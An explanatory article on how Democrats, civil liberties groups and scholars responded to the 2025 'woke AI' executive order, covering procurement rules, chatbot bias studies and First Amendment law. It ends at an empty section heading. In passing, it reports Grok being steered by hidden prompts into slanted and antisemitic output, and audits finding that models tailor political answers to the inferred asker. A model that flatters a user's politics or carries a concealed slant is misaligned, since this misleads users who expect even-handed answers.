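# How Democrats, civil liberties groups and AI ethics scholars answered the campaign against "woke AI"

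## What does the campaign against "woke AI" require of AI companies?

"Woke AI" is the name that President Donald Trump, his officials and many conservative commentators give to AI systems that they believe put progressive ideas about race, sex and gender ahead of accuracy. On July 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which told federal agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs) that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. LLMs are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to answer prompts in ordinary language, and they run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Democratic lawmakers, civil liberties and civil rights groups, and scholars of AI ethics objected. They argued that the order pressed private companies to change their speech, that nobody could define or measure neutrality in the way it assumed, and that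 it could undo work on racial and gender bias. How strong those objections are depends a good deal on what the government asks of companies, and officials have rewritten those requirements several times.

### The complaint and the order

In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini chatbot noticed that it often drew popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers as the wrong race or sex. Google paused Gemini's images of people and explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who later advised Trump on AI, was among the many who took the episode as proof of political bias in Silicon Valley.

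The episode is the first example in the order, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), though Trump does not name Google. He writes that developers had "trained" the model "to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy". DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion, meaning policies to widen representation and reduce discrimination. In his other two examples, one model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people while agreeing to do so for other races, and another answered that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Trump writes that government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models" in the private market, but that as a buyer it has an "obligation not to procure models that sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas".

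The order sets two requirements, which it calls the Unbiased AI Principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires LLMs to be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis", to "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and to "acknowledge uncertainty" where "reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The second, ideological neutrality, requires LLMs to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" whose answers are not slanted toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in what a model produces, except where the user asks for such a judgment or can easily see it.

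DEI is the only dogma Trump names, and he describes it in the order's statement of purpose, not in its definitions. His description includes conduct that few people of any party would defend in a government tool, such as "suppression or distortion of factual information about race or sex" and discrimination by race or sex. It also includes the "incorporation of concepts", naming critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. Social scientists study some of these concepts, and a truthful answer to a factual question may have to discuss them. The order leaves unclear whether discussing unconscious bias counts as incorporating it.

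A company could apparently sell the government a model with a point of view, so long as it did not hide it. The neutrality principle makes an exception for judgments that the user can see, and Trump directed the White House budget office to let vendors satisfy the principle by being open about their ideological judgments, for instance by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluation results. He told the office to allow for technical limits, to "avoid over-prescription", to leave vendors room for different approaches and, where practicable, not to make them hand over model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The office could also make exceptions for national security systems. Every new federal contract for an LLM must require compliance with both principles. A vendor that loses its contract because it failed to fix a breach within a reasonable period must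 pay the cost of taking the model out of service.

On the same day, the White House published its AI Action Plan, a broader policy program that directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework is voluntary guidance on finding and reducing the harms AI systems cause, but contract terms can make it enforceable. An early draft of the government's AI contract terms asked vendors for documentation consistent with the framework.

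### How a developer shapes a model's answers

The order's ban on "encoding" judgments makes sense only if one knows roughly how a judgment gets into a model. This can happen in several ways, which differ in cost and in how much of the model's behavior they affect.

Developers shape a model's answers first through its training data. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, so what developers collect and discard affects which facts and opinions it absorbs. After this stage, the model mostly continues whatever text it receives, which makes it a poor assistant. Developers therefore put it through post-training. They show it sample answers, have people or other models grade its replies, and adjust it toward the replies the graders prefer. The graders usually work from written guidelines, which strongly affect how a chatbot handles a question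 about abortion or policing.

An easier way to change a model's behavior is to edit its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives it before the user types anything. The developer can do this in an afternoon without retraining the model. Filters are separate software that blocks certain requests or replies. A company that builds on another developer's model can add its own system prompt and filters, or have the model consult documents the company supplies, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A vendor can fairly easily write a special system prompt for one customer, but a change in post-training usually affects everyone who uses that model, inside or outside government.

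### What agencies must ask for

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had 120 days to turn the order into guidance and took three weeks longer. Its director, Russell Vought, issued memorandum M-26-04 on December 11, 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeats the order's two principles almost word for word, but omits "such as DEI" after "ideological dogmas" in the neutrality principle. In *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025), Axios noted that the word "woke" appears only in the title of Trump's order, and compared the guidance to the way government treats high-risk contracts.

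Most of the memo concerns paperwork. An agency that wants to buy an LLM must ask every vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses of the product;
- a model, system or data card, a document that typically summarizes training, known risks and test scores;
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, for which a general inbox will do.

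A large AI company already publishes most of this. An agency may also ask more detailed questions if its planned use of the model calls for more assurance. It can ask how the developer shaped the model's answers, including what it did in pre-training and post-training that affects factual accuracy, how system prompts tell the model to respond when information is contradictory or open to interpretation, and what its safety filters block. It can ask for the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests, and Vought gives the example of paired prompts on political topics. It can also ask whether the developer trained the model abroad or modified it to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government, which could cover American states. If the vendor did not develop the model, the agency can ask what controls the vendor has added to it.

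Vought expects the relative importance of the two principles to vary by use. He writes that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents.

Agencies enforce these requirements through their contracts. Vought told them to label the relevant terms "material to eligibility and payment", so that an agency can terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct an identified violation. Under the memo, a wrong or slanted answer is not by itself grounds for termination. The label also exposes vendors to liability under the False Claims Act, because a contractor that knowingly misrepresents its compliance with a material term can owe the government triple damages.

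Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their buying procedures and give staff a way to report offending outputs. Where practicable, they should amend existing contracts before extending them. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encourages agencies to apply the memo to those systems where they can. Models that an agency uses under a free open-source license are also exempt, but they must be checked before use. The memo expires after two years, in December 2027, unless the OMB director extends it.

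The binding rule covers LLMs. For image generators, which produced the images of Vikings that are the order's best-known example, agencies need only draw on the guidance where practicable.

### The GSA clause, from March to October

Many agencies buy technology through the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buying agency, so its standard terms reach a large share of federal AI purchases. GSA first circulated a draft AI clause in January 2026, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). The version that drew wide attention came on March 6. Most of the nine pages of *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026) deal with data and ownership, but one paragraph covers the Unbiased AI Principles and departs from the order in two ways. It asks only for "commercial efforts"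 to comply, but it leaves out the exception for judgments that the user prompts or can readily see. That exception let vendors disclose a viewpoint instead of removing it. Without it, the neutrality principle reads as a plain ban on such judgments.

GSA also reserved the right to test a model at any time for "unsolicited ideological content", among other things, using benchmarks it did not have to reveal. A separate provision barred AI systems from refusing to produce outputs because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", a term that would have covered many of the safety rules AI companies write for their products.

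The revision of June 17 removed the reference to DEI. In *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) nonetheless judged this the one area where GSA had become stricter, because vendors now had to "ensure" compliance outright. The new text, quoted in Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), named ways a vendor might embed a judgment: training data selection, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), retrieval references and system prompts. As Letson and colleagues pointed out, this extended the clause to companies that only configure somebody else's model. In exchange, vendors gained some procedural protections, which Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists as written notice, a chance to fix the problem before termination,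 and an explanation of the government's finding.

It is less clear whether the ban on refusals survived. Pullin and her co-authors, of the law firm Jenner & Block, reported that GSA had dropped it. Letson and his co-authors, of Holland & Knight, listed it among the provisions that stayed. At least one of the firms misread the draft, and their disagreement made it harder for vendors to work out whether their safety policies were still allowed under the contract.

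Technology companies disliked the June draft too. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, counted more than 75 comments. The data analytics company Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the clause. Palantir, Nvidia and Microsoft worried mostly about responsibility for open-source and third-party models, but the neutrality language also drew direct criticism. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM and Oracle, argued that "neutral" and "nonpartisan" were too unclear for engineers to turn into technical measures. It saw a contradiction between telling vendors to reduce bias and suggesting that they must not filter a model's outputs. It objected to secret tests because companies cannot build to a specification they cannot see, and it asked GSA to require only "commercially reasonable efforts".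 The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' group, made a narrower point in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), arguing that its members often do not control the model and so generally cannot "guarantee model neutrality".

At the end of September, GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its own buying regulations that takes effect as policy without formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use it immediately, and it became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, 2026. The wording in the last column comes from *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

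| | March 6 draft | June 17 draft | In force from October 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the duty | "must make commercial efforts to ensure" | must "ensure" | "must use reasonable efforts" |
| Factual answers | "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" | "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" | "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" |
| Dogmas | "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" | "ideological dogmas" | removed |
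| Judgments | must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" | must not "intentionally introduce or embed partisan or ideological judgments" | removed |
| Government tests | "unsolicited ideological content" | "unsolicited ideological content" | "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Suspension of use | "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed" | "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed" | "at any time" |
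| Cost of removing a model after termination for cause | vendor pays, no cap | capped, percentage left blank | capped at 25% of the affected order |

Vendors now promise little more than a softened version of the truth-seeking principle. The neutrality principle survives mainly as something the government may look for. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) found that vendors must still supply, on request, documentation and testing methods tied to the "Unbiased AI Principles", although GSA cut the list of those principles. The government can suspend a model "at any time", whether or not it finds bias. So a company has fewer specific promises to break than it had in June, while an official who dislikes a model's answers has, if anything, more room to act.

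Industry groups share the credit for this retreat with the several civil liberties groups that had filed comments against the same language. The Business Software Alliance had asked in July for a phrase very close to "reasonable efforts", and *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reported that the text includes changes industry groups had requested. Industry did not get everything, since the government kept its own tests. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, told Will that the changes "reflect how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually".

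However, GSA cannot repeal Trump's order to put both principles into every new LLM contract, and that order and Vought's memo still stand. An agency that buys through GSA may therefore add terms that the GSA clause no longer contains. The law firm Wiley, in its October alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, expected GSA to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule, the government's main catalog of pre-negotiated contracts, on November 6. A formal rulemaking with another round of public comment is to follow and could change the clause again, but GSA had set no dates for it when it issued the clause.

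## What did Democratic lawmakers tell the companies?

Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected to the order on the day Trump signed it, before OMB or GSA had written the contract terms. His office announced letters to the heads of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) in *Markey says Trump's AI Action Plan and Executive Order are "factually baseless"* (2025).

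In the letters, Markey (2025) argued that chatbots were not "woke" and that the order would be unconstitutional even if they were. He wrote that Republicans "continue to mistake fact-based outcomes for bias against conservatives". As part of his constitutional argument, he said that many of these companies hold federal contracts worth millions or billions of dollars, so the order gives them a strong reason to keep their chatbots from producing "speech that would upset the Trump administration". He compared the order to Trump's pressure on universities, news organizations and law firms, and urged the executives to fight it as some of those institutions had fought that pressure.

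Markey described the order more broadly than Trump had written it, saying it would bar agencies from contracting for any AI algorithm that was not "free from top-down ideological bias", a phrase from the AI Action Plan. The order covers only LLMs and gives vendors the option of disclosure. Neil Chilson, a Republican and former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, defended it on that ground. "It doesn't even prohibit an ideological agenda," he told the Associated Press in *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025), published by The Star. Jim Secreto, a former Commerce Department official under President Biden, told the AP the order was "softer but still coercive" compared with China's direct regulation of chatbots, because companies would censor themselves to keep their contracts. Both men may be right, since the order allows disclosure, but a company that discloses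 a progressive guideline to this administration takes a commercial risk.

Markey's factual argument is weaker than his constitutional one, but the constitutional argument does not depend on it.

### Grok and the double standard

Markey's main evidence about chatbots was a single X post from May 1, 2025, in which xAI's chatbot Grok wrote that "xAI tried to train me to appeal to the right". Markey argued that Republicans in Congress would have opened an investigation if ChatGPT or Gemini had written that its developer trained it to appeal to the left.

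He may well be right about Congress, but the post is poor evidence about Grok. A chatbot produces plausible replies from its training text and whatever it can look up, not from a record of how it was trained, and by May 2025 many people had already accused Musk of skewing Grok's answers.

The instructions xAI gave Grok are much better evidence. New York Times reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, under the different system prompts xAI had used over time. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, one question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the May prompt, Grok declined to answer. In June, Musk publicly complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" on this subject and promised a fix. With the July 6 prompt, which told Grok to be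 "politically incorrect", it answered that the left had been associated with more violence. Fortune (2025) reported that the July instructions also told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased".

By July 11, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions. However, about a third of its answers, mostly on social issues such as abortion, had moved to the left, according to the Times, as quoted by FlowingData (2025). A version of Grok that xAI sold to businesses, which lacked these instructions, gave much more neutral answers. So xAI did steer its public chatbot to the right, sometimes after its owner complained, but it only partly controlled the result.

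This supports Markey's charge of a double standard better than the post he quoted. In July 2025 Grok also praised Hitler. Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025), an NPR story, reports that few right-wing commentators responded. Days later xAI won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million, as did Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. But the episode also helps the order's defenders, because it is a clear case of a developer deliberately giving a chatbot a political slant, which the neutrality principle targets. It also shows a weakness in relying on disclosure. xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, but the programmer Simon Willison noticed that the published history was missing a line the company blamed for the antisemitic posts.

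### The studies of misinformation

Markey also cited research on why social media platforms penalize conservative users more often, and argued that those users' behavior was the cause.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, studied Community Notes, the system through which users of X attach corrections to misleading posts. X publishes a note only if users who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful. The researchers collected 218,382 English-language notes proposed between January 2023 and June 2024, and estimated each poster's party mainly from the accounts the poster followed. Of the 19,569 posts whose notes were rated helpful in this way, Republicans had written about 70% and Democrats 30%. Republicans did not outnumber Democrats on X, so the number of users in each party could not explain the gap.

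*Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) summarizes the second, older study, which Mosleh and four co-authors conducted on 9,000 Twitter users. Half had shared a pro-Trump hashtag in October 2020 and half a pro-Biden one. By July 2021 Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group. But the Trump group had also shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites, and that result held when politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites. Rand, a co-author of both studies, cautioned that these users did not represent Americans in general. The analysis showed that unequal suspensions do not prove the platforms were biased, but it did not rule out bias.

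The same reasoning partly applies to chatbots. If one party's supporters more often share false claims, an accurate chatbot will contradict them more often, and they may see this as bias. But neither study tested a chatbot, and many political questions have no factual answer.

### How far do chatbots lean left?

Two months before Markey wrote, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had released a study of political slant in chatbots. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that they put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans judge the answers. On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven.

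This result is awkward for Markey because the study behind it used the same safeguard as the research he cited. Renault and colleagues trusted a note when people who usually disagree both found it helpful, and here people from both parties saw the same slant. "Fact-based outcomes" can't explain much of the slant, because many of the questions were about values, such as whether to abolish the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that abolition "promotes fairness", without mentioning victims' families or deterrence.

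Some of the findings are awkward for Republicans. People judged Google's models the least slanted, and on average statistically indistinguishable from neutral, although the order's first example is a Google product. They judged xAI's models the second most left-leaning, after OpenAI's. Instructing a model to be neutral made its answers seem less slanted and more trustworthy, so a vendor could reduce perceived slant without retraining. Hall acknowledged that perceptions are an imperfect measure, since an answer can be accurate and still seem biased.

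Later tests using other methods mostly gave similar results. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports results for six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the Political Compass Test, a 62-item questionnaire scored here from −2 (left) to +2 (right), the models averaged between −1.23 and −0.42. The researchers also compared the models' answers to 1,540 survey questions with those of American respondents. Every model was closer to Democrats than to Republicans on a modest majority of the questions, between 57% and 63%. The answers shifted to the right when the prompt presented the person asking as a conservative Republican, so such tests may partly measure a model's guess about who is asking.

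The effect also appears with real users, though it is small. In the days before the 2026 midterm elections, Princeton researchers had 160 ChatGPT users ask the same election questions with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations on and off. In the preliminary results, memory moved answers toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations (Algorithms+Elections Project, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). Two AI judges found an outright voting recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

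The largest figure comes from a Washington Post test in June 2026, in which ChatGPT presented positions associated with the left in 80% of its answers, according to the Israeli news site Walla (2026). The evidence on Grok is less consistent. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) reports in its literature summary that most leading models lean left of center, but it cites one evaluation that places Grok with this majority and another that found Grok the only right-leaning model of eight.

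On this evidence, Markey was wrong to call the complaint baseless. Most chatbots lean left of center on American political questions, though how far varies a lot with the model and the test. The tests cannot establish why. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who advised Trump, said the bias in Google's image generator was "100% intentional", whereas Google called it an overcorrection. AI scholars told NPR in July 2025 that there was no proof that anyone had designed a major chatbot to give liberal answers. Post-training could produce a lean without any such plan if the graders prefer answers that sound progressive. The cause matters because the order forbids developers to encode judgments "intentionally", and a slanted answer does not show whether the developer intended the slant.

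### What the companies did

None of the six companies took up Markey's call when the Associated Press asked about the order that week. OpenAI said it was waiting for detailed guidance but believed ChatGPT already met the requirements. Microsoft declined to comment. xAI pointed to a statement calling Trump's AI announcements a "positive step" but did not answer a question about how the order would affect Grok. Anthropic, Google and Meta did not immediately respond.

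IT Brew's *Woke AI not yet part of private–public partnerships* (2025) reports that technology companies said in September they had not yet made "anti-woke" models for the government, even as they offered federal agencies large discounts. OpenAI and Anthropic then published their own tests.

OpenAI's came first, on October 9. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with each question phrased in five ways, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 then graded the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased) for faults such as stating political opinions as its own or covering only one side. The worst scores for two older models were 0.107 and 0.138, and OpenAI reported that the GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias. Charged liberal prompts reduced objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI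 also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics.

Anthropic followed on November 13 with a test that anyone can run. It pairs a request from a left-leaning perspective with one from a right-leaning perspective, and grades whether the model helps equally well with both. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) gives these scores for even-handedness:

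| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 66% |

Claude did the grading, and the choice of grader affected the scores. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes repeating part of the test with GPT-5 as the grader. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a polite non-answer as even-handed and Claude did not. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* reported scores of 95% and 96% for two newer models and said that outside groups, including the Foundation for American Innovation, were helping with a broader review.

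High scores here do not contradict Westwood and his co-authors, because a model can write equally good essays for and against the death penalty on request and still favor abolition when someone asks what the country should do.

### The 2026 letters about the Pentagon

Democratic senators wrote about pressure on AI companies again in 2026, this time over military use of their models. The Defense Department had asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human decision-making. The department threatened to cancel Anthropic's contract, label the company a "supply chain risk", and force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defense.

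On February 27, hours before the department's deadline, Markey and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. In the letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), they called the threats retaliation and pointed out a contradiction in them, since the department was treating Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it. By then Anthropic was resisting the government much as Markey had urged companies to do in 2025, but the dispute was over weapons and surveillance. Neither senator mentioned political neutrality or the order.

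Mark Warner of Virginia and five Democratic colleagues wrote to AI companies on March 25, after Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to *Warner Leads Colleagues in Pressing for Answers on AI Companies' Engagements* (2026), from Warner's office, the letters went to xAI, OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division, which had reportedly agreed in principle to military use on the department's terms. The lawmakers asked the companies to explain by April 3 which models the military had, whether contracts required a human to oversee autonomous weapons, and when a company would tell Congress about unlawful use. They did not ask the companies to resist.

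## Does the order violate the First Amendment?

Markey told the companies that the order violates the First Amendment. Several lawyers who also dislike the order are more cautious, because the First Amendment protects private speech from the government but gives officials wide freedom to decide what the government buys and says. An agency has a much stronger legal position when it turns down a chatbot for its own staff than when it uses a contract to change what a company tells the public.

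### What the government may do with its money

The government may take sides when it speaks, and in *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) the Supreme Court applied this principle to programs the government pays for. The justices voted 5–4 to uphold rules that barred federally funded family planning projects from counseling patients about abortion, partly because clinics could still give that advice in separate programs. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), they upheld a law requiring the agency to consider "general standards of decency" when it awarded grants to artists, but warned that they would view the case differently if officials used grants to penalize disfavored viewpoints.

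The government may not, however, use its money to control speech it isn't paying for. Lawyers call this limit the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a law requiring groups that took federal money to fight AIDS abroad to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court reasoned that the law made the groups profess the government's view as their own, outside the work the money paid for. Officials may not use threats to suppress speech either. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court unanimously allowed the National Rifle Association to sue a New York regulator for allegedly pressing insurers to drop the group because of its gun advocacy.

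Existing contractors have some protection too. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas trash hauler said his county ended his contract because he criticized its officials. The Court held that contractors, like public employees, can sue over such retaliation. Judges then weigh the contractor's right to speak against the government's interests as a customer, using the *Pickering* test from an earlier case about a schoolteacher.

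### When an agency rejects a model

Suppose an agency is testing a chatbot for its staff. An official asks whether unconscious bias affects hiring, the chatbot answers that it does, and the agency buys a competitor's model instead.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the order "likely constitutional" in a Lawfare article, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* excerpted. On a Lawfare podcast, *Renée DiResta and Alan Rozenshtein on the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and DiResta, 2025), he argued that the government may hold a viewpoint and choose tools that suit it, and that *Rust* even lets it pay for some private speech and not for other speech. A company can still sell what he called "WokeGPT" to everyone else. He saw no problem with asking vendors to disclose their system prompts, since a buyer needs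 to know what it is buying.

In the Washington Post article *Trump is targeting 'woke AI.' Here's what that means* (Oremus, 2025), Samir Jain, vice president of policy at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties nonprofit, objected that the order rules out certain left-leaning viewpoints but not right-leaning ones. He suspected that officials would call any information about transgender care "woke", and said this was "inherently a point of view".

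Jain is right about the examples. Conservatives associate every concept Trump lists with the left, and Sacks told reporters that "really DEI is the main one", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). But the neutrality principle forbids developers to encode partisan judgments of any kind, and Vought dropped the mention of DEI when he turned the principle into guidance. A law dictating what all chatbots say would almost certainly fail as viewpoint discrimination, meaning government action that favors or punishes speech for the opinion it expresses. Viewpoint discrimination matters much less when the government picks a tool for its own use.

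Jain accepted that the government has some latitude to restrict speech, provided the restrictions relate to how it will use the product. By that standard, an agency could require a tool that advises its hiring managers to give careful answers about hiring. It would struggle to justify restricting what a model used only to summarize cybersecurity incidents can say about unconscious bias.

Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, asked whether the government would bar Grok. The answer would help show whether officials apply the order evenly, because xAI deliberately steered Grok to the right. There is little evidence so far. The Defense Department gave xAI a contract, but it did so before Trump signed the order, and national security systems are exempt. If civilian agencies rejected a model for a hidden progressive guideline but accepted one with a hidden conservative guideline, a challenger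 would have much better evidence of viewpoint discrimination than the order's wording provides.

Critics also say the order is too vague to be lawful. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025) cites Justice Antonin Scalia's warning in a 2015 case that vague laws invite arbitrary power. But that case concerned a criminal sentencing law. In *Finley*, the justices tolerated a standard as loose as "decency" because the government was awarding money, not punishing anyone. Vagueness is a better argument against the order as policy than as a reason for a court to strike it down, although a vague order makes it easier for an official to hide a political motive.

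### When a contract changes the public's chatbot

Now suppose the agency will buy the chatbot only if the company also changes what the chatbot tells the public about unconscious bias. The company would have a strong case under *Alliance for Open Society*, because the agency would be using a contract for staff software to control what the company says to everyone else.

The order does not demand this, and Trump writes that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that contracts can have the same effect without such a demand. The EFF concedes that the First Amendment lets the government "purchase only services that reflect government viewpoints". But it argues that the government is not allowed to use this power to influence what information is available to the public, and that companies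 often pass on to ordinary users the changes they make to win lucrative contracts.

Other civil liberties groups share this worry. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) said the version of the contract rule in the AI Action Plan "may have downstream impacts on free speech" and could censor how AI talks about race, gender, climate or inequality. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, argued in *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) that if a company changes its model to please the government, a student researching climate change will probably get much the same answers as an Environmental Protection Agency employee evaluating grant applications.

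R Street, a free-market think tank, thinks the order is unlikely to conflict with the First Amendment because it does not directly regulate how anyone makes or uses an LLM. This reasoning is too hasty, because the Court struck down the law in *Alliance for Open Society* even though it did not directly regulate anyone either. Groups could avoid that law by declining the money. R Street also warned that letting the government define "ideological bias", even for contracts, could set a dangerous precedent.

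Rozenshtein's better reply is that the effect on the public will probably be small. Companies can comply by disclosing a system prompt, and can easily write a different one for each customer. Developers would find it much harder to remove an ideology from a base model, the model that pre-training produces, because that model learns from much of the internet. He acknowledged that if federal purchasing greatly changed what models tell ordinary users, challengers could base a First Amendment argument on that change.

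His reply largely omits post-training, which is easier to steer than pre-training and usually affects every customer. Renée DiResta, a Georgetown researcher, said on the same podcast that she had seen people raise First Amendment concerns about this stage. GSA has dropped its draft language on fine-tuning and training data, but agencies can still ask about post-training under Vought's memo. But the memo lets vendors evaluate their own models, which gives them less reason to rebuild their public models. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) criticized this self-evaluation as a weakness.

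The law is fairly clear if a contract openly requires a company to change the chatbot it offers the public, but unclear if the company does so on its own because one version is cheaper to maintain than two. The government would call that a business decision. To win, a challenger would probably need evidence that officials had threatened the company or had intended the order to change the public version too.

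### When an answer costs a company its contract

Finally, suppose the agency buys the chatbot and asks for no changes. A user then posts the public version's answer about unconscious bias, it spreads online, and the agency cancels the contract.

The Brennan Center worried about this more than about the order's text. It pointed out that Trump had recently threatened to cancel SpaceX's federal contracts after falling out with Musk, though he backed down. Amazon had sued the first Trump administration, accusing it of steering a $10 billion cloud contract to Microsoft because Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, owned The Washington Post. A court later dismissed the suit after the Pentagon drew up a new contract and gave Amazon a share.

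State officials had already objected to individual chatbot answers. Brookings reported that in July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. A federal official with the same complaint could cancel a company's federal contracts, which Bailey had no power to do.

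A company that lost a contract this way could sue under *Umbehr*. If officials had first told it to change the answer or lose the contract, it could also cite *Vullo*. Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, described the order itself in roughly these terms to The New York Times in *The Chatbot Culture Wars Are Here* (Roose). She said the administration seemed to be telling companies they would lose federal money for outputs it disliked, and that this "seems like an unconstitutional act of jawboning". Jawboning means pressuring private companies to suppress speech that the government could not ban. Her description fits a threat over a public answer very well, but it fits the purchase of an internal tool less well because the government is then choosing output it will use itself.

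Even the government accepts that the Constitution applies to such cases. At a hearing in the Anthropic litigation, a judge asked a Justice Department lawyer whether the *Pickering* test would apply if officials said they were acting to stop unfair criticism of the president. According to Lawfare, the lawyer said it would, and that the government would have to prove a legitimate interest.

The company would still have to show that the chatbot's answer was its own speech, although nobody at the company wrote it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that social media companies express themselves when they choose which posts to show, but it did not rule on chatbots. To support its First Amendment claim, the company could point to the guidelines and grading that shaped the answer, but doing so would come close to admitting that it had "intentionally" encoded a judgment,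 which the order forbids in models sold to the government.

It would also have to prove why the agency canceled. The GSA clause lets the government suspend a model "at any time", so an official could suspend it and blame cost or performance. Greg Lukianoff, president of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, worried about this sort of discretion. R Street quoted him as saying that things "always get hairy" once officials decide what such principles require. He did not argue that the principles themselves were unconstitutional.

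### The Anthropic rulings

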